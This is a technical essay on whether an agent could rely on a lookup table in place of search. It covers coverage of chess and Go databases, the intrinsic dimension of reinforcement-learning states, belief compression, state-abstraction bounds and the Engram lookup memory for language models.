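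A bigger database doesn't help much, because the depth at which rare sequences start to dominate is 1 + ln N, where N is the number of games. Adding one half-move to that depth takes 2.7 times as many games. According to *Large-scale Analysis of Chess Games with Chess Engines* (2016), games recorded since 2010 last 82 half-moves on average. Taken literally, the formula implies that a database would need about 10^35 games for common sequences to dominate for that long.

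*Weiqi games as a tree* (2015) found the same kind of power laws in Go as in chess. For a collection of 90,000 games, the chess formula gives a depth of about 12 moves. In *Moves to Unique Game* (2017), Kierulf checked almost 90,000 professional Go games and found that the median game diverged from all earlier ones between moves 11 and 12. The two figures are close, although they don't measure exactly the same thing.

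These counts treat two games as different if the same moves came in a different order, which is usually irrelevant to what a player should do next. In the dial game, ignoring order reduced 10^20 histories to about ten million. In chess openings it seems to save very little. *Slow structures, fast degrees of freedom, and the morphology of chess openings* (2026) took a catalogue of named openings and cut each one off after ten half-moves. This left 682 different sequences, which led to 619 different positions, a saving of 9%. (The catalogue lists recognised openings, not games that people played, so the saving in real games could be different.)

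Positions in complete games also repeat surprisingly little. The 2016 analysis covered almost five million games, which contained 270 million different positions. At 82 half-moves per game, the total counting repeats would be about 410 million. Every position that occurs more than once accounts for at least two of the 410 million, so at least 130 million must have occurred exactly once. By the Good–Turing estimate, a position from a new game would be missing from a table of these positions at least 30% of the time. The true figure is probably a good deal higher, since some opening positions occur many thousands of times.

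The misses are more common later in the game. *Matilda* (2026), which describes a program for predicting human moves, compared players' later games with their earlier ones. The same player had already made the same move in the same position in 34.6% of cases before the tenth half-move, but in only 0.7% past the twentieth.

In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) tracked database coverage through to the end of the game. They simulated 50 games, choosing each move from a chess engine's top three, and looked up every position in a database of 2.7 million games between strong players. New positions appeared beyond move nine. Coverage was lowest around move 30, with about 20 pieces on the board. Human games can stay in the database longer, because players know some popular lines more than 30 moves deep.

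Coverage then rose again from about move 49 because Pleiss and colleagues also counted any position with seven or fewer pieces as covered, not because players repeat each other in endgames. They did this because endgame tables already include every such position. These tables are working lookup tables, but they don't rely on concentration. They include positions that nobody has reached, which is feasible only because so few pieces are left.

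Players' habits can also change. In Go, the first new move of a game tends to come later as the historical record grows, because there are more old games to match. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) found that after superhuman Go programs appeared, players began to leave the record earlier. A table of the most common professional openings would then have become less useful, even though the rules had not changed.

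### What misses cost

Small gaps in coverage add up over a long task. If a table covers 95% of remarks, the figure Wallace gave for ALICE, and misses are independent, then it has about an 8% chance (0.95^50) of getting through 50 turns without a miss. To get through 50 turns 95% of the time, the table would have to cover 99.9% of remarks, which means reducing its missing mass by a factor of 50. At a = 2, that takes 50 times as many entries, or two million instead of Wallace's 40,000. At a = 1.1, it takes 50^10 times as many, or about 4 × 10^21.

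Assuming that misses are independent is probably too pessimistic for conversation, because people who bring up an obscure subject tend to stay on it, so misses cluster. In the extreme case, 5% of conversations would fall entirely outside the table and the other 95% entirely inside it. Average coverage per remark is 95% in both cases, but the share of conversations without a miss rises from 8% under independence to 95% under extreme clustering.

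A miss does little harm if the default response is nearly as good as the right one and the mistake doesn't make later steps harder. Small talk often meets both conditions, so after a miss ALICE could often change the subject without spoiling the conversation.

Every position without an entry counts as one miss in a coverage figure, but in chess the harm from a miss varies greatly. A program with no entry for a position could play a random legal move. Pleiss and colleagues give two examples of the resulting loss, measured in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. In a position reached by ten random moves from each side, the random choice lost 88 centipawns, a bit less than a pawn. In another, where they had placed the pieces on random squares, it lost 992, more than the value of a queen, because it gave up the chance to promote a pawn.

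Missing mass can also understate how useful a table is. The controller with 20 thermometers would almost never find an exact match in its table, but the nearest entry would work almost as well.

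## How low-dimensional are the states that agents reach?

The thermometer controller can rely on the nearest entry because its readings have an *intrinsic dimension* of one. The intrinsic dimension of a set of states is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within it. If claim (b) is true, the states that many agents reach have a low intrinsic dimension, and a table needs entries only near those states.

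### How the table grows with dimension

Suppose d coordinates locate a state, and a table divides each coordinate's range into steps of length r, where r is a fraction of the range. One coordinate gives 1/r cells, two give (1/r)^2, and d give (1/r)^d. If each cell has an entry at its centre, every state is within r/2 of its cell's entry along each coordinate.

| Intrinsic dimension | Cells at r = 0.1 | Cells at r = 0.05 | Cells at r = 0.01 |
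|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10^5 | 3 × 10^6 | 10^10 |
| 13 | 10^13 | 8 × 10^16 | 10^26 |
| 40 | 10^40 | 10^52 | 10^80 |

At one byte per entry, 10^13 cells would fill ten one-terabyte drives. If 10^15 entries is again the most anyone could build, a table can cover 15 dimensions at r = 0.1 but only seven at r = 0.01. These figures don't depend on the number of sensors.

The formula assumes that the states fill a d-dimensional box. Real sets of states may be curved, broken into pieces or mostly empty, and for those a better measure is the *covering number*, the smallest number of balls of radius r that cover the set. If the table has an entry at the centre of each ball, every state is within r of an entry. For a smooth d-dimensional surface, the covering number grows roughly as (1/r)^d as r shrinks, so the two measures usually agree.

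### Robots that learn to move

*Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces* (Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris, 2025) gives the most direct theoretical support for claim (b). It proves a limit on the dimension of the set of states that a learning agent reaches. The limit depends on how many things the agent controls, not on how many it senses.

Tiwari and colleagues model the state as a list of numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, and the action as a list of d_a numbers, such as the torques at the joints. The state drifts on its own, and each action number adds a push proportional to its size. Nothing in the environment is random. The policy is a neural network with one hidden layer that takes the current state as input and outputs an action. To make the mathematics tractable, they replace the network with a linear approximation around its random starting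 weights, then let its width grow to infinity while the size of the training steps shrinks to zero.

In the theorem, the agent starts in one fixed state and runs for a short time δ. A single policy would trace a one-dimensional curve, however many sensors the robot has. But training is partly random and could have produced many different policies, so the theorem covers the states that any of them would reach. Those states concentrate near a surface of dimension at most 2d_a + 1. The probability of being far from the surface falls exponentially with distance, apart from an error of order δ^3.

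The number 2d_a + 1 is the sum of three parts. Over a very short time, the agent can move the state only in the directions of its d_a pushes, which gives the first d_a dimensions. A moment later the pushes have changed, because a torque at the hip has a different effect once the leg has swung forward. These changes could point in many directions depending on the policy, but in a very wide network the random differences between policies average out, and the change in each push stays close to one typical direction. The changes therefore add another d_a dimensions, and the drift adds one more.

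Cheetah, a simulated runner that moves in a vertical plane, has six joints, so its bound is 2 × 6 + 1 = 13. Its sensors normally report 17 numbers. At r = 0.1, the theorem therefore shrinks the table from 10^17 cells to 10^13, which makes an impossible table feasible, but only at this coarse resolution. (In the proof sketch, the bound rises to 2d_a + 2 when the running time can vary. It may be 2d_a + 3 for policies from different stages of training, though this is only suggested informally. Each extra dimension makes the table ten times larger.) A robot with 20 motors has a bound of 41, which is far too high for any table.

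Tiwari and colleagues also measured the dimension directly for four simulated robots. They trained each robot several times with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, which improves a policy by trial and error, and recorded the states that the trained policies visited. To estimate the dimension, they compared each state's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the first in one dimension, about 15% further in five dimensions, and less than 2% further in 40. For all four robots, the estimated dimension was below 2d_a + 1 and far below the number of sensor readings.

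These samples came from whole runs, so they go beyond the short times that the theorem covers. But each robot had learned only one task, and a steady gait repeats the same cycle of states, so low estimates would be unsurprising even without the theorem.

Tiwari and colleagues' other experiment is more informative. It used a chain of up to ten numbers in which each number is the rate of change of the one before, like position, speed and acceleration. The agent has one control, which pushes the last number. This system is *fully reachable*, meaning that the right sequence of pushes can take the agent from any state to any other. They ran 1,000 random policies from their family of networks and collected 500,000 states. The estimated dimension stayed at or below three, the value of 2d_a + 1 for one control, even when the chain had ten numbers.

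The low dimension in this case comes from the policies, because the environment allows the agent to reach any state. A network that reacts smoothly to the current state, with weights that stay near their starting values, reaches only a small fraction of the possible states. A controller that planned an unusual sequence of pushes could leave the surface, and a table with entries only for states on the surface would be of little use to it.

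### What the bound leaves out

The theorem covers only the states near one starting point over a short time, and the surface may tilt differently around the next starting point. An agent's states could therefore lie near a 13-dimensional surface during every tenth of a second and still spread through all 17 dimensions over its lifetime, just as the almost two-dimensional pages of a book together fill a solid block.

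An earlier paper, *On the Geometry of Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces* (Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris, 2023), made a much stronger claim. It argued that, under certain conditions, the states reached by all smooth policies together form a surface of dimension at most d_a + 1 globally, not just locally. If that held generally, a table covering every state Cheetah ever reaches would need only seven dimensions. The chain example suggests why the later result is narrower, because a single control can steer the system through all ten dimensions if any smooth policy is allowed.

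The 2025 theorem also assumes a deterministic environment, although its authors expect it could be extended to bounded random disturbances. And it assumes the agent sees the full state, so the table can use the current state as its key. The argument from counting histories is strongest when the agent sees only part of the state and has to remember what has happened.

### Robots that are unsure where they are

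When some information is hidden from an agent, it can act on its belief state instead of its history. In the dial game the belief was a single probability, but for a robot on a map with 799 squares it is a list of 799 probabilities. The robot could in principle hold any such list, but Roy, Gordon and Thrun (2011) noticed in *Finding Approximate POMDP Solutions Through Belief Compression* that the beliefs robots reach in practice are much alike. A navigating robot's probability is usually concentrated in one small area or a few. These areas shift, grow and shrink as the robot moves, but the probability rarely scatters across the whole building.

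They first tried principal components analysis, a standard method that describes each belief as a weighted sum of a few fixed patterns. It did badly even on a toy maze with two circular corridors, where three numbers determine the belief: the most likely position along the corridor, how certain the robot is of that position, and the probability of being in the top corridor. The method needed 10 to 15 patterns, and some of the probabilities it reconstructed were negative.

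So they switched to a variant that takes the exponential of the weighted sum. This keeps every probability positive and penalises errors about unlikely places more heavily. Four patterns were then enough for the toy maze. In two realistic simulations, the method compressed beliefs over about 800 squares to five numbers and beliefs over about 2,000 squares to six. It learned the patterns from only 500 sample beliefs in each case.

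Roy and colleagues then divided the compressed space into cells and worked out the best action for each in advance. In one test, the robot had to reach a spot in a corridor without knowing which of two places it had started from. A controller that acted on the most likely position declared success in the wrong place about half the time. Under the new policy, the robot drove past the goal to a lab door, used the door to work out which way it was facing, and came back. The comparison of plans had happened before the robot set off, even though the detour looks like planning done along the way.

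In a harder problem, a robot searched for a person wandering around a map with 20,230 squares. Six numbers again described the robot's beliefs well enough, but an evenly spaced grid over those numbers would have needed too many cells, so Roy and colleagues varied the cell size. Their first variable grid performed poorly. After they refined the cells where the model's predictions did not match experience, the robot found the person almost as quickly as a controller that always knew the person's location. A policy based on ordinary principal components, with 40 patterns and 500 grid points, took about six times as long.

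This is the best evidence for claim (b) in a task with hidden information. The task was still quite favourable to the claim, because the person moved at random and wasn't trying to escape. The robot also needs a lot of computation to find its key, because it has to update a probability for every square on the map and then fit five or six numbers to the result. Roy and colleagues expect the method to fail when beliefs don't have this simple structure. They add that nobody had made variable-sized cells work beyond "a few tens of dimensions at best".

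### When dimension is the wrong measure

Dimension can also make a problem look harder than it is. Hsu, Lee and Rong, in *What Makes Some POMDP Problems Easy to Approximate?*, studied a game called Tag, in which a robot chases a target around a grid of 29 squares. The robot knows its own position but sees the target only when they share a square. There are 870 possible states, so a belief is a list of 870 probabilities. A planning program solved the game approximately in less than a minute. Hsu and colleagues found that the reachable beliefs had a dimension of at least 860, so low dimension does not explain the speed.

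The covering number explains much more. Because the robot always knows where it is, nearly all of the 870 probabilities in any belief are zero. The reachable beliefs fall into separate groups, one for each position of the robot. Together the groups span hundreds of dimensions, but each has only about 29. At r = 0.1, the formula gives 10^870 cells for the full space and about 29 × 10^29, or 3 × 10^30, for all the groups combined.

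The second figure is 840 orders of magnitude smaller but still far too large for a table. Both figures are rough because they ignore the constraint that probabilities add up to one. The program succeeded by sampling some of the beliefs the robot could reach and estimating the values of others from those. Hsu and colleagues prove that a small covering number makes approximate planning fast, but a practical program may work even when the covering number is large.

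In *Covering Number as a Complexity Measure for POMDP Planning and Learning* (Zhang, Littman and Chen, 2021), the covering number predicted the difficulty of several small benchmark problems far better than the number of states did, for both planning and learning. It also doesn't grow with time in the way that makes tables of histories so large. *A Covering Framework for Offline POMDPs Learning using Belief Space Metric* (2026) attributes the exponential complexity of current methods for learning from recorded data to their explicit use of histories, and uses covers of belief space instead.

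But the covering number of a realistic problem may itself be huge. Kim and Kurniawati (2025) warn in *Partially Observable Reference Policy Programming* that a good cover may need to be so large that updating every entry even once would take far too much computation. Their planner therefore concentrates on beliefs that a promising policy is likely to reach.

### Photographs and words

Many agents have to respond to images or text, where the dimensions look less promising. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) estimated the dimension of standard image collections from the distances between similar images. For MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits, they got between 7 and 13, depending on how many neighbours they used. They got 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and 26 to 43 for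 ImageNet, a much more varied collection.

An ImageNet picture in this study has 150,528 pixel values, so an estimated dimension of 43 is a large reduction. It still gives 10^43 cells at r = 0.1, and the lowest estimate gives 10^26. The estimates depend on assumptions that nobody can fully check, such as that the images lie near a smooth surface. The method did give a dimension of about ten when Pope and colleagues tested it on artificial images from a generator with ten adjustable inputs.

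They also trained networks to tell two breeds of dog apart in artificial images. The networks needed more examples to reach the same accuracy when the intrinsic dimension was higher, but changing only the number of pixels made almost no difference. This is good evidence that networks exploit low dimension, but they can't do so by filling in a grid. ImageNet's training set of about 1.3 million images would occupy fewer than one in 10^19 of the grid's cells, even at the lowest estimate of intrinsic dimension. Yet the best classifier that Pope and colleagues list labelled nearly 89% of the test images correctly, so it must use regularities that extend far beyond neighbouring cells. This doesn't mean that it searches, since labelling a photograph doesn't involve comparing plans.

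ImageNet may also be a poor model of what a particular agent sees. If a wheeled robot moves through an empty building with constant lighting, its position and heading determine the whole camera image, so the images vary along only three dimensions. Every moving object and every lamp that someone might switch on adds more. A lookup table could therefore be feasible for an agent that stays in one building, but probably not for one that might go anywhere.

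For text, it is doubtful whether there is a smooth surface at all. A language model begins by converting each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested whether these embeddings lie on a smooth surface in four open models (GPT2, Llemma7B, Mistral7B and Pythia6.9B). On such a surface, the number of neighbours within a small distance of a token should grow as a fixed power of that distance, and the power is the dimension. In all four models, they found tokens where the growth rate changed too abruptly for this to be plausible. The dimension also varied greatly between tokens, and was about 53 near the "#" sign in GPT2.

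Robinson and colleagues argue that such irregularities can carry over into a model's output, so that two prompts with the same meaning may get noticeably different responses. However, they measured single tokens, which doesn't give the dimension of whole conversations. The step from token to embedding is itself a lookup, with one stored entry for each token, and it works without any smoothness because the vocabulary is small enough to list. Smoothness matters only when a table has to use one entry for many different inputs. Sharing entries is risky with language, since "turn off the alarm" and "don't turn off the alarm" differ by one word and call for opposite actions.

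### How quickly the right response changes

A cell needs only one entry if one response is good enough for every state in it. Suppose that using an entry at distance r from the true state loses at most L × r in value, where L measures how quickly the values of the available actions change from state to state. To keep the loss within some tolerance ε, the table needs r = ε/L, and therefore about (L/ε)^d cells. Doubling L multiplies the size of the table by 2^d, which is 32 in five dimensions and 8,192 in 13, so a low dimension helps much less if values change quickly.

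A small table can play well even when the best action changes suddenly. In the dial game, let p be the probability that the prize is on the left. A bet on the left wins a dollar with probability p and otherwise loses two, so on average it pays p − 2(1 − p). This is positive only when p is above 2/3, so the best action switches from passing to betting there. But a player who bets at p = 0.66 loses only two cents on average, because the two options are almost equally good near the boundary. A table with 100 entries for p would therefore play almost perfectly.

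Hsu and colleagues prove a general version of this for beliefs. They measure the distance between two beliefs by adding up the absolute differences between their probabilities. If the distance is at most δ, the best total rewards that an agent can expect from the two beliefs differ by at most δ times the largest possible total. So in a table keyed on beliefs, the value can't jump suddenly between close neighbours.

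In chess, however, this guarantee does not help. Both players see the whole board, so each is certain of the position, and two beliefs that are certain of different positions are as far apart as beliefs can be. No ball with a radius below one covers two positions, so the covering number is the number of positions.

One could instead measure distance by counting the squares on which two positions differ. Many positions would then be close together, but L would be enormous, since moving one pawn by one square can turn a win into a loss. For a small table to play chess well, its key would have to group positions that call for the same move, even if the boards look different.

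## When can a table keyed on features replace a table keyed on histories?

Claim (c) is that many histories require the same behaviour, so a table can group them by that behaviour instead of by their surface form. This helps only if there are few groups and the agent can tell which group its current history belongs to.

### Counting the classes

For any policy, such as the best one for some task, decision equivalence sorts all histories into classes. After any two histories in the same class, the policy acts the same way if the same observations follow.

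The number of classes is the smallest number of memory states an agent needs to follow the policy exactly. The proof follows the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about simple machines that read strings of symbols. If an agent has fewer memory states than there are classes, then two histories from different classes must leave it in the same state. From then on, it responds identically to identical observations. But for some sequence of observations, the policy requires different actions after the two histories, so the agent acts wrongly after at least one of them. Conversely, one memory state per class is enough, because the old class and the new observation together determine the new class. The agent's table then needs one entry for each pair of class and observation.

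The dial game has only three classes after the last reading: bet left, bet right and pass. It can have more classes earlier, because two histories that both require a pass now may require different bets a few readings later.

A thermostat shows how large the saving can be. Suppose it reads the temperature every minute in whole degrees, with 40 possible readings. It starts heating below 19 degrees and stops at 21, and it starts cooling above 25 and stops at 23. There are about 2.6 million possible sequences of readings after four minutes and about 10^2,307 after a day, but every sequence leaves the thermostat in one of three settings (heating, cooling or off). A table keyed on the current setting and the next reading therefore needs only 120 entries (three settings times 40 readings) to run the thermostat for any length of time.

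Suppose an agent hears k random bits and then has to repeat them in order. Any two of the 2^k possible histories differ in at least one bit, so they require different actions at some point. The table must therefore distinguish all 2^k histories, whatever features it is keyed on. For 50 bits, that is about 10^15 histories.

Allowing some mistakes doesn't help much. An agent with m memory states can recite at most m different strings, so its probability of getting the whole string right is at most m/2^k. It does better if each correct bit counts separately. With about 34 million memory states, it could remember 25 of the 50 bits and guess the rest, getting three-quarters of the bits right on average.

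The task of repeating a thousand bits has 2^1000 classes, or about 10^301, but it is easy because the bits fit in 125 bytes of memory and the agent only has to play them back. A large number of classes rules out a table with an entry for each class, but it doesn't show that the agent has to search or do anything harder than copying.

### Pradeep's name

McDermott's judge sets the same kind of task when he says that his name is Pradeep and that he will ask for it later. Histories in which the judge gives different names are not decision-equivalent, because they call for different answers when he asks. With 10,000 possible names, merging equivalent histories still leaves at least 10,000 classes.

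McDermott's register saves space in another way, by using blanks. The pattern "My name is" followed by a blank matches every name, and the program copies the stored name into a blank in a later reply.

*Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Fox, 2016) describes a construction that suggests replacing histories with features still leaves a table. The construction treats the agent's memory as part of the environment, so reading the memory is another observation and writing to it is another action. The agent itself then has no memory. Its policy is a list of rules, each pairing a memory state and an observation with a new memory state and an action, and an ordinary table can hold that list.

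But an ordinary table needs a separate entry for every name the register might hold, which brings back the duplication the register was meant to avoid. Leaving blanks in the stored replies avoids these extra entries, but filling in a blank produces a reply that nobody stored. If a lookup table may compute nothing beyond finding the key, a table with blanks doesn't qualify.

A looser definition has the opposite problem. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, follows a table that lists, for each internal state and each symbol it might read, what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. A few dozen entries are enough for a machine that can run any program, including a chess engine. So if a program can consult its table any number of times and has unlimited writable memory, we can't tell whether it searches from the fact that it uses a table.

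To tell whether a table-driven program is searching, it helps to look at what it does between an observation and an action. A program that used its registers to hold candidate moves and their scores would be searching, even if a table controlled every step, but one that only copied a name would not.

### Which situations can share an entry

Decision equivalence depends on the right policy, which the designer of a table usually doesn't know. Reinforcement learning researchers have therefore studied other criteria for merging states, a process called state abstraction. In 2006, Li, Walsh and Littman sorted the existing proposals into five kinds, which Walsh, Li and Littman summarise in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a task in which the agent sees the current state, and the state and action determine the probabilities of the next state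 and reward. The value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows a given policy.

The table below shows whether the agent can still find the best policy after merging states. Planning means calculating a policy from a known model of the task. Q-learning estimates the value of each action by trial and error.

| What merged states have in common | Does planning find the best policy? | Does Q-learning find it? |
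|---|---|---|
| Rewards and dynamics | Yes | Yes |
| Value of every action under every policy | Yes | Yes |
| Value of every action under the best policy | Yes | Yes |
| Best action and its value | Yes | Yes, though the estimates may never settle |
| Best action only | Not always | Not always |

Each criterion is looser than the one above it, so it can merge more states. In an example from Walsh and colleagues, an agent moves on a small grid and can also change a colour and a counter, each with d possible values. Without merging, the number of states grows as d². If merged states must agree on the value of every action under the best policy, the counter can be ignored and the number grows as d. If they need only share the best action and its value, the colour can be ignored too, and the number no longer depends on d. Merging by best action alone also discards the agent's vertical position,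 and planning then produces a worse policy.

A planner can choose badly if it merges states that share a best action but differ in value. Suppose an agent at a junction can pay a dollar to enter room A, where a drawer contains ten dollars, or enter room B for free, where the drawer is empty. In both rooms the best action is to open the drawer. If the planner merges the rooms and gives them equal weight, it treats each drawer as worth five dollars. After the entry fee, room A seems worth four dollars and room B five, so the planner sends the agent to room B, where it gets nothing.

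Yet a table with two entries would be perfect: go to A at the junction, and open the drawer in a room. A table that only stores actions can be smaller than one that supports planning or Q-learning. Walsh and colleagues note that policy search, which looks for good policies directly instead of estimating the value of each action, may still work when states are merged this way.

### How much approximate merging costs

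Two situations rarely have exactly the same values. In *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) therefore let states share an entry if, for every action, their values under the best policy differ by at most ε. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that a reward t steps away is weighted by γ^t, with γ below 1. They prove that the resulting policy loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² in total expected reward.

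Errors of up to ε at each step add up over the future, so the estimated value of an action is wrong by at most ε/(1 − γ). The agent may overestimate one action by this much and underestimate another by the same amount, so the action it chooses is at most 2ε/(1 − γ) worse than the best. It can make such a mistake at every step, so its total loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ)².

If γ is 0.9, the largest possible total reward is 10 and the bound is 200ε. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 1% of that total requires an ε of at most 0.0005. If ε is 0.05 or more, the bound is at least 10 and so guarantees nothing.

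Merging states with similar rewards and dynamics has a much weaker guarantee, because small errors in many transition probabilities can add up. The bound grows with the number of original states. With a million states and a discount factor γ of 0.9, the allowed difference ε between merged states would have to be below about 6 × 10^−9 for the bound to be informative.

*Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (Hutter, 2014) applies the same idea to whole histories, with almost no assumptions about the environment. It shows that merging histories can work even if the merged states don't behave like an MDP. This implies a single upper bound on the number of states needed for every environment.

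A rough calculation shows why such a limit exists. Suppose the agent has three possible actions and γ is 0.9. Each action's value lies between 0 and 10, so steps of 0.0005 divide its range into 20,000 intervals. Histories whose three values fall into the same intervals can share an entry, which gives 20,000³, or 8 × 10^12, entries. At one byte each, they would fit on eight one-terabyte drives, however many histories there are. (With 30 actions, the same calculation gives about 10^129 entries, so the limit is useful only when there are few actions.)

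If the agent could find its key easily, this would almost settle the matter in favour of the concentration reply. But the key lists how good each action is, so finding it is now the hard part, as with the chess table keyed on the best move. Abel and colleagues similarly point out that exact merging often requires solving the task first, "thereby defeating the purpose of abstraction". Approximate merging, by contrast, can use knowledge an agent might have before solving the task. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that it also lets a designer choose how aggressively to merge.

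Hutter's limit also doesn't restrict how much the agent has to remember to work out the key. In the bit-repeating task, a table with two entries would be enough during the recital, one for "the next bit is 0" and one for "the next bit is 1". The agent would still have to remember all the remaining bits to know which entry to use. So a task can need only a small table even when it has a huge number of decision-equivalence classes.

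### When recent observations are enough

The simplest feature map keeps only the last few observations. This often works for physical systems, because two successive positions of an object show roughly how fast it is moving. Fox notes that agents have played Atari video games successfully with only the four most recent screen frames as input. He also warns that the best policy without memory can be arbitrarily worse than the best one with it.

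A window can fail for the thermostat. If the room stays at 20 degrees all night, no number of overnight readings is enough to determine whether the heating should be on, because that depends on whether the temperature was last below 19 or at 21 or above. The thermostat can solve this by using its current setting as a register.

Old observations become redundant if newer ones are informative enough. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) made this precise for partially observed MDPs (POMDPs) in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*. They assume that if two beliefs about the hidden state differ by some amount, the resulting predictions of the next observation differ by at least a fixed fraction g of that amount. For example, g is 1/2 for a sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise. They assume nothing about how the hidden state changes.

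Suppose one observer has the correct belief about the hidden state and another has no idea what it is, and both then watch the same t steps. Golowich and colleagues prove that the expected difference between the two observers' beliefs is at most S(1 − g⁴)^t, where S is the number of hidden states. An agent that remembers only the last t steps is in the second observer's position, so the theorem also bounds the expected error in that agent's belief.

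With 100 hidden states and g at 1/2, the limit falls below 0.01 after 143 steps, however long the agent has been running. But with 100 possible observations and four actions, a table keyed on windows of that length would need about 10^372 entries. Under the theorem, the table doesn't grow exponentially with the length of the agent's life, but it is still too large to build. The theorem is a worst-case result, and much shorter windows may be enough in practice.

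Golowich and colleagues also prove that, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no algorithm can find near-optimal policies for all such problems in polynomial time. Without their assumption, near-optimal policies may not even have a reasonably short description. They point out that in some classic hard examples the agent gets no information about the hidden state. A later paper, *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022), uses the same fading of old information to help an agent learn in an environment it doesn't know in advance.

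Old observations also soon stop being useful if the next hidden state depends very little on the current one. For such cases, Kara, Bayraktar and Yüksel (2025), in *Near Optimal Approximations and Finite Memory Policies for POMDPs with Continuous Spaces*, prove an upper bound on the loss from using only the last N steps. The bound is proportional to α^N, where α must be below 1 and depends on both the sensors and how strongly each hidden state depends on the previous one.

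Each extra step in the window multiplies the loss limit by α but also multiplies the size of the table by the number of observations times the number of actions. Suppose there are ten observations, three actions and a discount factor of 0.9, and the loss must stay within 1% of the largest possible total cost. If α is 0.1, the formula requires a window of four steps and about eight million entries. If α is 0.5, it requires 12 steps and about 5 × 10^18 entries, which is far too many to store.

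This result gives no guarantee for the dial game, because the prize never moves and so the environment forgets nothing. Golowich and colleagues' theorem does apply, since enough recent readings show where the prize is without the older ones. Neither kind of forgetting helps with Pradeep's name. If he mentions it once and then talks about the weather for an hour, his recent remarks don't reveal it, and the program needs either a register to store it or a window that covers the whole conversation.

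### Lookup tables inside learning systems

Some learning systems use tables keyed on features. In model-free episodic control, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2016, an agent playing video games records the highest total reward that has followed each action in each situation. In an unfamiliar situation, it averages each action's records from the most similar situations and usually takes the action with the highest average. Neural episodic control, from 2017, uses a neural network to learn the features used as the key. Both methods learned faster at first than the standard deep-learning agents of the time. Other researchers have used hashing, which turns a screen image into a short code, to count how often an agent has been in similar situations. They then reward the agent for reaching rare ones.

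Episodic control is a borderline case of search, because the agent compares a few candidate actions by their stored scores. But the agent doesn't generate plans or look ahead, and storing the highest-scoring action for a familiar situation in advance wouldn't change its behaviour.

Cheng, Tian and colleagues at DeepSeek and Peking University developed a much larger example, a lookup memory for language models called Engram (*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, 2026). Their starting point is that language models spend computation on recognising fixed phrases. In an earlier experiment they cite, a model needed about six layers to get from "Wales" to "Diana, Princess of Wales".

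Engram uses the last two and the last three tokens as keys. It first merges variants of the same token, such as capitalised and lower-case forms, which reduces a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23%. That still leaves almost 10^15 possible three-token sequences, so Engram hashes them into a much smaller number of slots. Unrelated sequences sometimes share a slot, so Engram looks up each sequence in eight separate tables to limit the effect of these collisions.

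The entries are not finished responses but lists of numbers, learned in training, that feed into the model's further processing. Before using an entry, the model compares it with its representation of the context and calculates a weight between 0 and 1, which should be close to 0 if the entry doesn't fit. Cheng and colleagues found high weights at the ends of names and stock phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way".

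One experiment compared two mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their specialised subnetworks, or experts, for each token. Both models had 26.7 billion parameters and were trained on the same 262 billion tokens. One had 72 experts. The other had 55 and put the 5.7 billion parameters this freed into a lookup memory. The model with the lookup memory scored 60.4% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 55.9% on BBH, a set of reasoning problems. The model without it scored 57.4% and 50.9%.

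The larger gain on reasoning is surprising for a memory of short phrases. Cheng and colleagues attribute it to lookup freeing the early layers for other work. As evidence, they found that representations in layer 5 of the model with Engram were most similar to those in about layer 12 of the other model.

With its memory switched off, the trained model kept only 29% of its original score on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, but 93% on C3, a reading-comprehension test. This shows that the model had stored its facts in its memory, but not that it needed a lookup table to store them. The comparison model, which never had a lookup table, scored 48.8% on TriviaQA, almost as high as the other model's 50.7% with its memory switched on.

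Lookup also adds little running time. The keys depend only on the tokens, so the computer can fetch the entries before the model needs them. When Cheng and colleagues added a table with 100 billion parameters, stored in ordinary memory outside the graphics processor, the models slowed down by less than 3%. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) argues that this predictability makes the tables suitable for shared pools of memory, which would reduce hardware costs.

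Even so, the table works best as a minor part of the model. In smaller experiments, Cheng and colleagues varied the split between experts and lookup memory among the parameters that are idle on any given token. The best share for lookup was 20–25%. At about 60%, the model did roughly as well as one with no lookup memory, and beyond that it did worse. They conclude that "memory cannot replace computation" under these conditions.

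Giving part of a fixed budget to longer, four-token keys made the results slightly worse, probably because it left less room for the more common two- and three-token sequences. The table therefore handles short, frequent phrases, while the network handles everything that depends on longer context, including whether a retrieved entry is relevant.

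## What does it cost to fill a small table, and when is search cheaper?

Even when a small table would be enough, something has to work out what goes in it. Roy and colleagues' robot could look up its detour to the lab door only because a planning program had compared routes beforehand. So the concentration reply requires both that a small table exists and that the base optimizer can fill it using fewer resources than working out actions at run time would take.

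### Small tables that are hard to find

Hsu and colleagues, who used the covering number to explain why the game of Tag was easy, proved that planning is fast if the agent can reach only a few kinds of belief. Their program explores the tree of possible futures from the starting belief. When it reaches a belief close to one it has already evaluated at the same depth, it reuses the old value and stops exploring that branch. The running time therefore grows roughly with the square of the covering number.

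That covering number accounts for every belief the agent could reach, even by acting foolishly. A table for a competent agent needs entries only for the beliefs that a good policy leads to, which may be far fewer. But Hsu and colleagues proved that when only those beliefs are few, even approximate planning is *NP-hard*. A fast method for it, meaning one whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, would give a fast method for every problem whose answers are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

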